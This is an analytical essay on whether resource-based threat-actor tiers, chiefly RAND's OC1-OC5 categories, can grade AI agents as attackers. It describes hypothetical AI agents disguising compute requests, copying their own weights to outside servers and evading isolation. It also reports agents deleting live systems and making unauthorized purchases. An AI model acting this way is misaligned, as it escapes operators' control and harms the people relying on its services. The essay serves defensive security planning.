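# Grading AI Systems by Their Resources on the Threat-Actor Tiers Used for Human Attackers

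## Attackers, resources and AI systems: the question and its terms

Security planners sort attackers into tiers by the resources behind an operation: people, money, time, equipment and access to the target. Most scales put lone amateurs at the bottom and the cyber services of leading states at the top. In AI security, the best-known scale has five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up for the research institute RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

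A defender who plans against "a criminal group" or "a leading state" relies on a tier of this kind. The tier provides assumptions about what any such attacker could bring, so the defender can choose suitable locks, staff and monitoring without knowing which group will attack or when.

Companies now also run AI systems as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with their own accounts, software tools and computing power. An agent could end up working against its operators. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case inside an AI company's research network. The agent obtains extra computing power through requests that look routine, and copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. Can a defender assign that agent to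 a tier, as with a criminal group, and use the tier to decide what protection is needed?

### Threat models and threat actors

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what might cause a harm, with what resources, against which target and by which steps. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One developer, Magic, worries about a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing power, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This description is a fragment of a threat model,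 because it includes an actor, resources and a target but not the steps.

The term *threat actor* is harder to define when it might apply to software. NIST's entry for the term collects definitions from several publications. The narrowest, "an individual or a group posing a threat", excludes AI systems. The broadest, "the source of risk that can result in harmful impact", would include a flood. A usable definition between these two is a person, group or system that could deliberately or effectively act against a defender's interests.

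For AI systems, the word "effectively" matters most. Bollinger and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt the live system, which put a service out of action for 13 hours. They say the agent was working as designed, but customers lost service just as they might have through sabotage.

### Intent, capability and resources

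A tier can mix three properties of an attacker: what it wants (intent), what it can do given suitable means (capability), and what means it has (resources). NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* partly separates them. Assessors who follow it rate a hostile actor on separate scales for capability, intent and targeting, meaning how specifically the actor has picked out the organization. An adversary rated moderate on intent wants particular sensitive information or a foothold in the organization's systems, while one at the top of that scale wants to cripple or destroy a core function.

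The capability scale, however, combines expertise, resources and opportunities in a single rating. An adversary at the top has very sophisticated expertine and ample resources, and can create openings for continuous, coordinated attacks. An adversary at the bottom has very little of any of these. A single rating works well enough when the three rise together, as they often do in human organizations, because those with money can hire skilled people. But an expert with little money has no obvious place on the scale. An AI system can easily be such an expert, very good at finding software flaws but with only a small budget and two accounts.

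Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, when testers draw out its best performance and it has all the resources it needs. (Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and "loss of control" means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop a system.) Because the definition assumes ample resources, a capability test leaves open what the system could do with the resources it really has. A resource grade is an attempt to fill that gap. The playbook calls what a system tends to do in real use its "propensity", which is the nearest equivalent of intent.

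Assigning a resource grade requires no assumption about intent. Neither does Zhang's classification of people who might misuse AI, which rates six attributes that are all capacities. Technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge belong to capability, while organization, infrastructure, money and time are resources. Because it rates each attribute separately, the classification can describe actors who are strong in some and weak in others, such as Zhang's example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or infrastructure but a good deal of knowledge and time.

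Assessors have good reasons to leave intent out when the actor is an AI system. Analysts infer a human attacker's intent from ideology or motive. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an AI system's intent depends on its training and on what that training rewarded, and that outsiders may not see either. They also concede that the phrase "threat actor" encourages people to treat software as a person. Critics have compared some AI safety research with the 1970s work that credited apes with more language than they had. Bollinger and colleagues keep the phrase for its structured vocabulary and say they are not offering a theory of machine intention. A resource grade needs even less theory, because an assessor can count accounts and dollars without deciding what, if anything, the system wants.

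Grading by resources leaves out intent and targeting, which in NIST's method help assessors judge whether an attack will begin at all. An adversary with no interest in an organization is not expected to attack it. Resources affect how far an attack could go once it has begun. Two AI systems with the same accounts and budgets get the same resource grade, even if one has behaved impeccably for a year and the other has already tried to switch off its monitoring. Defenders therefore need another way to estimate the likelihood of an attack.

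### Affordances, permissions and deployment context

Human attackers own, hire or steal their resources, while an AI system starts with whatever its operators connect to it. Most of the terms used here to describe those connections come from the playbook. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which an AI system can affect the world, such as a tool, an account or a network connection. A permission is authorization to use an affordance in a given way.

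An agent that sorts a company's incoming mail might be able to reach the mail server, which is an affordance, but have permission only to read messages. Conversely, an agent may have permission to send mail but run on a machine with no route to the server. It can't use that permission until somebody makes the connection.

The deployment context is a use together with the environment in which the system serves that use. Stix and colleagues compare two military systems, one that scans and transcribes archive documents and one that helps to select targets. They share a military environment, but only the second counts as high-stakes. Context mostly determines how much harm a failure would do, so it describes the target in a threat model more than the attacker. A deployment is one AI system running in one environment for one use, from start to shutdown.

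A grader has to look at how permissions are enforced. If the mail server rejects every outgoing message from the agent's account, the read-only permission reduces the agent's resources. If the restriction is only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent still has the means to send. The playbook describes two incidents in which this second kind of restriction failed. An AI system deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts through a web browser, made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, despite training to ask for consent before irreversible actions. Both systems had the affordance despite the restriction, so a grade based on their stated permissions would have been too low.

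Apollo Research concentrated on these external factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. An operator can list a system's accounts, tools and spending limits without waiting for that agreement, which is also a reason to grade systems by their resources.

Grading by resources still has to take capability into account. According to the playbook, affordances determine how close a system gets to the ceiling of its capabilities, so the same affordance is more useful to a stronger system. A command line is a larger resource for a model that can find unknown software flaws than for one that cannot. A resource grade therefore holds only for a stated level of capability, and an operator who swaps in a newer model has to grade the deployment again even if every account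 and tool stays the same. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessment at set intervals and whenever the risk profile changes.

A further complication is whether the grader counts only starting affordances, which an AI system has when a deployment begins, or also reachable resources, which it could obtain during the deployment. In the playbook's example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Zhang draws a similar line for people, counting as infrastructure only the assets an actor already has. That line is fairly stable for people because they tend to acquire resources slowly, but Bollinger and colleagues expect that an AI agent could gather in hours what a human campaign gathers over weeks or months.

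### Tool or actor

In a threat model, an AI system can be a tool that a person uses or the threat actor itself. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish these cases by who directs the system. In malicious use, a person directs it to cause harm, and that person is the threat actor. In loss of control, the system acts outside human direction and is itself the threat actor, so far as the term applies. Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could run whole hacking campaigns unaided, may fall into either category, depending on whether an operator still controls them.

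AI used as a tool raises its user's tier. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, in which novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to leading language models were roughly four times as accurate as those with ordinary internet search. To assess such a user, a defender starts with the person's money, time and skill, then adds what the model contributes. Zhang's whole classification addresses AI used in this way.

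When the AI system is the actor, there is no human user whose resources could be the starting point, only what the deployment supplies and what the system can obtain from there. This is the case that raises the grading question, and existing categories fit it poorly. The NIST guide's taxonomy lists individuals, groups, organizations and nation-states as hostile sources of threat. It puts software under structural sources, alongside failing disks and power supplies, and assessors rate those sources only by the range of their effects. An agent that words its requests for computing power to look routine is software, but a rating designed for equipment failures doesn't account for its skill or its budget.

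Bollinger and colleagues describe two versions of the AI actor, which differ largely in their resources. The first, a "power-seeking agent", escapes its developer and has to gather computing power, money and network access as it goes. The second, "institutional compromise", has its resources from the start. The example is a military logistics system with authorized access to inventories, procurement, transport and budgets. It pursues efficiency targets so narrowly that, over six months, its decisions leave forward positions short of supplies, even though it doesn't steal anything or break into any system. Bollinger and colleagues consider this second version more pressing because AI systems already have the capabilities it requires.

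### What a useful tier has to do

To be useful to a defender, a tier has to specify the most an actor can bring to an attack and which protection is enough against it.

Many of the labels in current use fail on the first count. In the policies that Zhang surveyed, Microsoft refers to "a well-resourced and expert actor" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources", and some developers name no actor at all. Unlike Magic's undergraduate with three months and $1 million, a "well-resourced" actor has no ceiling, which becomes a problem as soon as somebody has to design a test. Zhang asks whether an evaluation should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker can spend, which "well-resourced" doesn't specify. For an AI system, the ceiling also has to last, because one that was correct at launch is little help if the system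 can raise it before anyone checks again.

The second requirement ties the tier to a defence. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting the research ideas behind AI models, shows one way to do this. It sets out five cumulative security levels, one for each level of adversary capacity. RAND leaves each organization to decide which level of adversary it wants to protect a given insight against, and the matching security level then lists the measures the organization would probably need.

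An AI grade could meet the first requirement and still fail the second. Suppose an assessor establishes that an agent has $500 to spend, one account and no way to obtain more. That limit is firm, and on money alone the agent would be graded an amateur. But if the account gives it access to the company's code repository, measures designed to keep amateurs out will not be enough.

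## RAND's five categories of operational capacity

An agent with $500 and one account looks like an amateur if the grader counts only money. RAND's categories also cover people, time, tools, earlier access to the target and help from a state. Nevo and colleagues created the categories to work out how an AI company should protect its model weights, and against whom, which is a narrower purpose than grading AI systems. A thief who copies the weights gets the product of the whole training effort and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

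### The five definitions

Each definition sets a rough upper limit. An operation falls within OC2, for example, if it is no more capable than one competent security specialist who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 on it. "Infrastructure" here means the attack tools, servers and accounts that an attacker already has.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure at the start | Access to the target at the start | State resources |
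|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | None listed |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | None | None listed |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outside groups; insiders have significant access but much less money and expertise | None listed |
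| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in various professions, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure | Not specified | Legal cover, interception of communications and more |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure developed over decades | Access developed over decades | As for OC4 |

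Resources increase unevenly from one category to the next. OC1 and OC2 each involve one person, but the OC2 attacker is more skilled, works for weeks instead of days and has ten times the budget. From OC3 to OC4, headcount and budget both grow tenfold, so the budget per person stays at $100,000. OC4 also has more time, a wider mix of professions and the backing of a state, which a criminal group usually cannot buy. At OC5, the budget per person rises to $1 million.

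In the table, the agent with $500 and access to the company's code repository fits only among the insiders in OC3. OC1 and OC2 both assume no prior access to the organization, so the agent's small budget doesn't place it in either.

### Operations on a single scale

The scale grades individual operations. A state or criminal gang has no fixed category because it can run large and small operations at the same time. Nevo and colleagues put a capable hacker group's operation in OC2 when the group has no particular target or gives the operation low priority. They estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. A state's priorities therefore affect the category of its operations, so the scale partly reflects intent, even though its definitions list only the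 means available to an operation.

Later users have tended to treat the categories as labels for actors. Zhang describes them as tiers that distinguish adversary groups. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses them to classify threat actors, and argues that OC1 actors will typically avoid well-guarded defence targets. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses OC levels to describe the attackers in nine models of cyber risk. One of these attackers is a crime syndicate of about ten people with around $1 million in resources.

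That shorthand omits the several months and the attack infrastructure in RAND's definition. It also treats a limit on spending for one operation as a measure of a group's wealth. This may do little harm for a gang, but it could be a serious error for an AI system, because a system that can request or earn more money could spend more on an operation than it has in its account today.

RAND defines its categories so that each includes the capacities of all the categories below it. Nevo and colleagues recognize that attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, but they accept the loss of detail so that they can roughly compare attackers on one scale. When an operation matches no definition exactly, they advise choosing the best fit and then adjusting the defences where the real threat differs from it.

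Operations are classified by the categories' definitions, and the titles are only examples of who might fall into each one. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets, hoping that one fails to block it, falls under "Amateur attempts." A member of a famous syndicate who spends two weeks and $5,000 on a private job, using personal tools, is running an OC2 operation, even though the title of OC3 names syndicates.

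RAND (2024) describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and real operations will often fall between them. A team of three specialists with $100,000 exceeds the OC2 limits on people and money but falls far below the OC3 limits. If the grader treats each definition as an upper limit, the team belongs in OC3, and the defender prepares for ten people and $1 million. This errs on the side of safety, but the extra protection can be expensive.

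### From a category to a defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts to connect attackers with defences. Six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent figures from the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in information security. Another four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two were specialists in insider threats.

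The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, the individual techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorized code and abusing stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and some that several experts knew from cases never made public.

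The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each OC category, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a category that had demonstrably carried it out.

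The following selection illustrates the range. A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix because the vendor and the wider security community don't yet know about it.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using single zero-days, found or bought | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days ("at scale") | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
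| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of all 38 vectors that score above 1 | 10 | 15 | 29 | 37 | 38 |

A measure against a given attack vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a computer's timing or stray electromagnetic signals, first score above 1 at OC4, so SL4 is the first level that protects the stored weights against the simplest attacks on stray signals. SL5 adds injected noise and deliberate delays. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at OC3, so SL3 is the level at which a company needs a programme against insider threats.

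The number of feasible vectors increases most between OC2 and OC3, so a defender who moves an expected attacker from OC2 to OC3 has to cover 29 vectors instead of 15. Eight more become feasible at OC4. OC5 adds only military takeover, but the attacks become much more reliable. Twenty vectors have the top score at OC5, compared with nine at OC4.

RAND based the levels on the scores, and also on how measures work together and how many could fail before an attacker reached the weights. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, partly because attackers differ in how many zero-days, or unknown flaws, they have. A monitoring program and a second layer of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with fifty can defeat both and continue. The researchers settled these requirements through repeated consultation with the experts, so a reader cannot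 derive the full levels from the scores alone.

The levels become much more demanding towards the top. At SL1 a company uses multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and logs who has access to sensitive data. At SL2 it stores weights only on servers, never on laptops. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people and hardware that limits how fast data can leave where the weights are stored. One of the two storage arrangements for SL5 is a completely isolated network, which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn that level into a security standard for AI data centres.

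The security levels correspond to the attacker categories less exactly than the dollar figures suggest. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching operations, or most of them, and SL5 as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that RAND puts numbers on the attacker but not on "likely". The objection is sound. The feasibility scores do contain probabilities, but these describe single techniques used against a lightly defended company, so they don't show how often a system built to SL3 would withstand a whole OC3 operation.

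People still use the levels for practical judgments. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. The difference matters because a company at level 3 can likely stop a crime syndicate or a malicious employee, while a company below it may not be able to. By either account, both companies lack the protection RAND specifies against a leading state's standard operations.

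### What a feasibility score assumes

A score describes one operation, so it doesn't reflect the number of attackers. Suppose a technique gives an amateur a 10% chance of success. It scores 1, and the rule assigns no measure against it at SL1. If ten amateurs try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nevo and colleagues warn that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of a breach, but the score stays the same. This omission matters most at the bottom of the scale, where there are many attackers.

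The scorers assume that the target is an average technology company with only commonly available protections, roughly those of SL1. If an attack vector bypasses a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assume that the target also has that defence. A technique counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the model weights, even if more steps are needed. Breaking into an employee's device that has no useful permissions does not count.

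The estimate combines whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. Willingness probably helps to explain why military takeover scores only 2 at OC5, since a state with an army could seize an office building but would rarely accept the consequences. A grader who applies the scores to an AI system therefore also adopts a judgment about what human attackers are prepared to risk, which is not part of the OC definitions.

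Nevo and colleagues also ask readers to treat each score as that of the category's most capable actor for that attack. (In a note to the scores they refer instead to a single "arbitrary" actor, which is hard to reconcile with this.) The choice matters most in OC3, where the score of 4 for finding zero-days plausibly reflects a professional syndicate and the 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems may well reflect an employee. If so, the OC3 column describes a composite attacker stronger than any real member of the category. A defender who must stop all of them can use such a column, but it overstates what any one actor could do overall.

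All 38 vectors are ways of stealing model weights. The researchers left out techniques such as poisoning a model's training data, because thieves are less likely to need them. The scores are therefore of little help in grading an AI system that does harm without stealing anything, such as Bollinger and colleagues' hypothetical logistics system that starves forward positions of supplies. The five category definitions are more general, so a grader can use them for other kinds of attack, but would have to make new estimates of feasibility.

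### Disagreement and unknown attacks

Nevo and colleagues found that experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about OC4 and OC5. Opinions varied little on ordinary digital break-ins but a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence, side-channel attacks and the supply of zero-days. Some experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A score of 3 at OC5 may therefore be the middle of a wide range, whereas a 3 at OC1 is closer to a shared estimate.

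The experts mostly agreed that they did not know how feasible attacks aimed specifically at AI systems were. RAND noted that the nature of all five of these attack vectors, along with social engineering and password guessing, could change very rapidly. The scores record feasibility in 2024, so they are least reliable where AI itself changes what an attacker can do.

RAND also assumes that capable states have methods outside the list. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of state attacks they knew of had never become public, and that an estimate based on detected attacks would be too low. The history of differential cryptanalysis offers some support. Researchers made it public in the late 1980s, when it could break most of the ciphers in use. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it, but an evaluator in 1980 who listed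 every published attack would have missed it.

### The cost of using a tool that already exists

Security analysts often judge an attack by its price. Nevo and colleagues give the example of an estimate that a flaw for taking control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An attacker who already has the flaw pays only the marginal cost of using it once more, which is far lower, so a defender who looks only at the price might wrongly conclude that only a rich attacker would use it. States routinely develop such tools and reuse them.

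The tools can also last for years. RAND cites a finding that a median of five years passes between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it. On the open market, individual zero-days cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million. The cheapest would use up the entire budget of an OC2 operation, and the most expensive would exceed the budget of an OC3 operation, but a state that found the same flaw three years earlier may not need to buy it. China requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state before they tell the product's maker, and the resulting stock of zero-days depends more on that law than on any operation's budget.

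Every use of a secret tool increases the chance that a defender will discover it. Even so, RAND estimates that a state able to break a widely used form of encryption could easily do so 10,000 times a year.

The budget in an OC definition covers only the specific operation. Earlier spending falls under infrastructure, which the definition does not measure in dollars. Two operations can each cost $10,000 and belong in different categories if one of them uses a state's stock of exploits. A small budget is therefore weak evidence of a weak attacker until the grader knows what the attacker already has.

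### Totals and starting conditions

The definitions count people, money and time as totals for the whole operation, so a grader can be sure of them only once it has ended. Infrastructure and access, however, are defined by what exists before the operation begins. This difference hardly matters for most human attackers. A syndicate's servers and tools take a long time to build, so its infrastructure on the first day is a fair guide to what it will have on the last.

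An operation's category can depend on how the grader counts resources acquired along the way. For example, an operation might start with $1,000 and no infrastructure, then obtain another $9,000 in its first week and use it to rent servers. Its total budget of $10,000 puts it in OC2, but its lack of infrastructure at the start fits OC1. The definitions contain no rule for servers acquired partway through, so the grader has to decide whether to ignore them or treat them as if they had been there from the beginning.

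An assessor can judge an AI system's infrastructure and access from its starting affordances, the accounts and tools it has at launch. The total budget has to include reachable resources as well, since money the system obtains after launch can still pay for the operation. RAND's definition asks for the total budget, so an assessor who counts only the launch-day balance will grade the system too low if it can get more.

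### The 2026 extension to research ideas

In July 2026 RAND applied the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reprints all five OC definitions unchanged. It also keeps the nine categories of attack and the pairing of security levels with OC categories.

The list of attacks grew to 44 vectors, of which RAND counts 38 as inherited and six as new. The new ones include shoulder surfing, the risk from former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of people in conversation). The two lists don't match item by item, so the number 38 is best taken as a sign of broad continuity. The 2026 overview has no separate entry for zero-days at scale or password guessing, both of which had scores in 2024, and it has one for seduction, which the earlier list lacked.

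Defences now have two sets of levels, one for weights and one for insights. A company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. The levels are separate because the assets leak in different ways. Weights are large files that a company can lock in one place, but a valuable research idea may fit into a short conversation at a conference. From level 2 upwards, the insight measures focus on dividing knowledge among people and systems so that few of them hold all of it.

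The scoring method also changed. Twenty experts took part in the main study, which centred on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated each vector yes or no, and RAND converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. A score therefore probably reflects how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how often it would succeed. The scores in the two reports are not directly comparable, although they look alike.

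In 2024, an amateur operation (OC1) scored 1 for tampering with the outside code that a company builds into its own software. In the 2026 study, attacks through the software supply chain scored highly at every level, including OC1. The definition of OC1 was identical in both years, but the asset and the rating method had changed, and experts may also have revised their view of how easy such attacks are. Each category specifies an attacker's resources, so someone still has to estimate what those resources can achieve against each kind of target in each period.

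The 2026 study includes AI systems among the means of attack. RAND warns that an internal coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted research to staff not authorized to see it. The study's scheme for sorting the experts' comments also has a heading for a misaligned AI system that leaks data, listed as a type of attack alongside password guessing and supply chain compromise. The five definitions still measure an operation in people, so anyone grading an AI system as the attacker first has to decide how many people it is equivalent to.

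## Ladders, profiles and point scores in other attacker classifications

RAND's five categories form a monotonic ladder, in which each operation gets one rung and each rung includes everything below it. Some other security organizations use a profile, which gives each attribute, such as skill or access, its own value. Others use a point score, which turns the attributes into numbers and adds them. The choice of method matters most for an attacker, such as an AI system, whose skill, money and access are at very different levels.

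### Ladders

The US Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) sorts attackers into six tiers, mainly by whether they can use known flaws, find new ones or create them. Staff numbers and time play little part. Tier I actors run malicious code that others wrote. Tier II actors write their own tools for flaws that are already public. Tier III and IV actors discover unpublished attacks. At Tier V, states create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI adds spies, bribery and physical access, and enough money and staff to run many such operations at once.

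The Board illustrates the top of the ladder with a Soviet operation against American diplomats. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen altered IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. A replacement part in each transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Even after a tip-off, about 25 National Security Agency engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the altered part. Fixing known flaws would not have helped, because the attackers had built a new flaw into the machine.

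The Board also used the tiers to choose responses. It recommended better defences against the low and middle tiers. It relied largely on deterrence against the top, because it considered protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers neither feasible nor affordable. It is doubtful that deterrence, which may work on a government, would also work on an AI system acting for itself.

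The ladder's criterion changes at higher tiers, which the single ranking obscures. The major difference between Tiers III and IV is scale, since Tier IV actors work in larger, well-organized teams. A brilliant individual therefore stays at Tier III, however original their attacks. The Board also warns that strong actors use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among weaker ones, so observers can easily grade them too low. A state may also lend its tools to a criminal group, which then has higher-tier capabilities that it did not develop.

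In 2013 the ability to find new flaws was fair evidence that an attacker had money and trained staff, but it no longer is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds and exploits flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. By the Board's main test, such a model reaches at least Tier III whatever it is connected to, so a copy on an isolated machine would get the same tier as one with administrator rights across a company.

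IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, approaches the ladder from the defender's side. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, develops the series with a committee called ISA99. Its four security levels match protective measures to the strength of an adversary. (They share the abbreviation SL with RAND's levels, but the two sets are unrelated.)

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* defines the levels. Level 1 protects against casual or coincidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate violations by attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation. ISAGCA, an industry alliance for automation security, describes level 4 as protecting against attackers with the same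 means and skills as level 3, but with "extended" resources and high motivation.

In these definitions, resources and motivation rise together, so a rich attacker with little motivation has no obvious level. The definitions also contain no amounts, so two attackers whose budgets differ tenfold could both have "moderate" resources.

Level 1 covers harm that nobody intended, but none of the levels fits an accident involving powerful tools. The Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system would belong in Level 1 by intent alone, but its means were greater than "casual or coincidental" suggests.

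For defenders, IEC replaces the single level with seven for each zone of a plant, one for each basic requirement: authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response and availability. A zone whose data are not secret might have the levels (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), which require strong authentication but only basic confidentiality. An operator could protect a system against an AI agent in the same way, with the strictest measures where the agent has the most access.

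### Profiles

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories wanted intelligence agencies to be able to warn American power companies about an attacker without revealing classified details. Their *Categorizing Threat* (2007) therefore rates attackers on seven attributes, three for commitment (intensity, stealth and time) and four for resources (technical staff, cyber knowledge, physical knowledge and access). It then ranks eight typical profiles, with level 1 as the most dangerous.

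| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time (at most) | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Decades | Several small groups | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Years | Several small groups | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Months | One small group | High | Medium | Medium |
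| 5 | High | Medium | Months | One small group | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Months | A few people at most | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Years | One small group | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Weeks | A few people at most | Low | Low | Low |

Unlike on RAND's scale, a higher rank on this one doesn't always mean more of every resource. A level 7 group has more people and more time than a level 6 attacker but ranks below it, because the level 6 attacker knows more. That seems reasonable, since a few competent people can be more dangerous than a larger group of novices. But these two levels contradict a rule that Duggan and colleagues state alongside the matrix, that more technical staff necessarily means greater knowledge.

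Duggan and colleagues' table has no column for money, because the value of currency changes and they found funding hard to translate into what an attacker can do. They call it a multiplier, which can improve an attacker's knowledge or access without changing the attacker's level. Funding can also reduce stealth, because a group that buys outside help is easier to detect. Leaving money out is an alternative to RAND's dollar limits, and perhaps a better one for an agent whose most useful resource is an account that cost it nothing.

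When an attacker matches no profile exactly, the grader picks the most similar one. This rule can fail badly for an AI system. The agent from earlier sections has $500 and an account that opens the company's code repository. If it were also expert at finding software flaws, a grader might rate it medium on stealth, lowest on time and staff, high on cyber knowledge, low on physical knowledge and high on access. These ratings leave out intensity because it is close to intent.

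Duggan and colleagues give no formula for similarity. If the grader counts exact matches, the agent fits level 8 best, with three matches out of six. This puts an expert with access to the company's code among the least capable attackers, near the vandals in West Virginia who felled trees onto power lines. If the grader instead adds up the steps between each pair of ratings, levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 tie for the best fit.

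Problems arise with combinations of ratings that Duggan and colleagues ruled out. They assumed that one person or a handful of people could not have high knowledge, because a group that small cannot maintain a research programme. They also assumed that high cyber knowledge never goes with low physical knowledge. Both assumptions may suit human groups, but a software agent can easily violate them. The six ratings still describe such an agent well, and information is lost only when the grader converts them into a level.

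A profile also depends on what the grader counts as one attacker. Duggan and colleagues attribute the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia to a high-level threat, but only by assuming that a single organization was responsible. If several groups had acted separately, each would need its own, probably lower, profile. Graders will likewise have to decide whether several copies of one AI model count as one attacker or several.

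STIX, a format for exchanging information about attackers, records skill and resources separately. (It is unrelated to the Stix of *The Loss of Control Playbook*.) OASIS (2021), the standards body behind it, announced version 2.1 as a standard in June 2021. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) has six suggested values for resources, from "individual" through "team" and "organization" to "government". A separate list has seven values for sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". OASIS separates the two because a highly skilled actor may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organized crime ring.

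The expert agent with $500 fits STIX fairly easily, as "expert" in sophistication and "individual" in resources. A crime ring that runs downloaded scripts would be "minimal" in sophistication and "organization" in resources. STIX records how the two attackers differ, which RAND's ladder does not do because it ranks them on a single scale.

The separation breaks down at the top of the sophistication list, where OASIS reuses the Defense Science Board's wording. An "innovator" is typically part of a well-funded professional team, and "strategic" actors are states. An analyst recording a lone agent's exceptional skill therefore has to choose a label that implies funding and a team.

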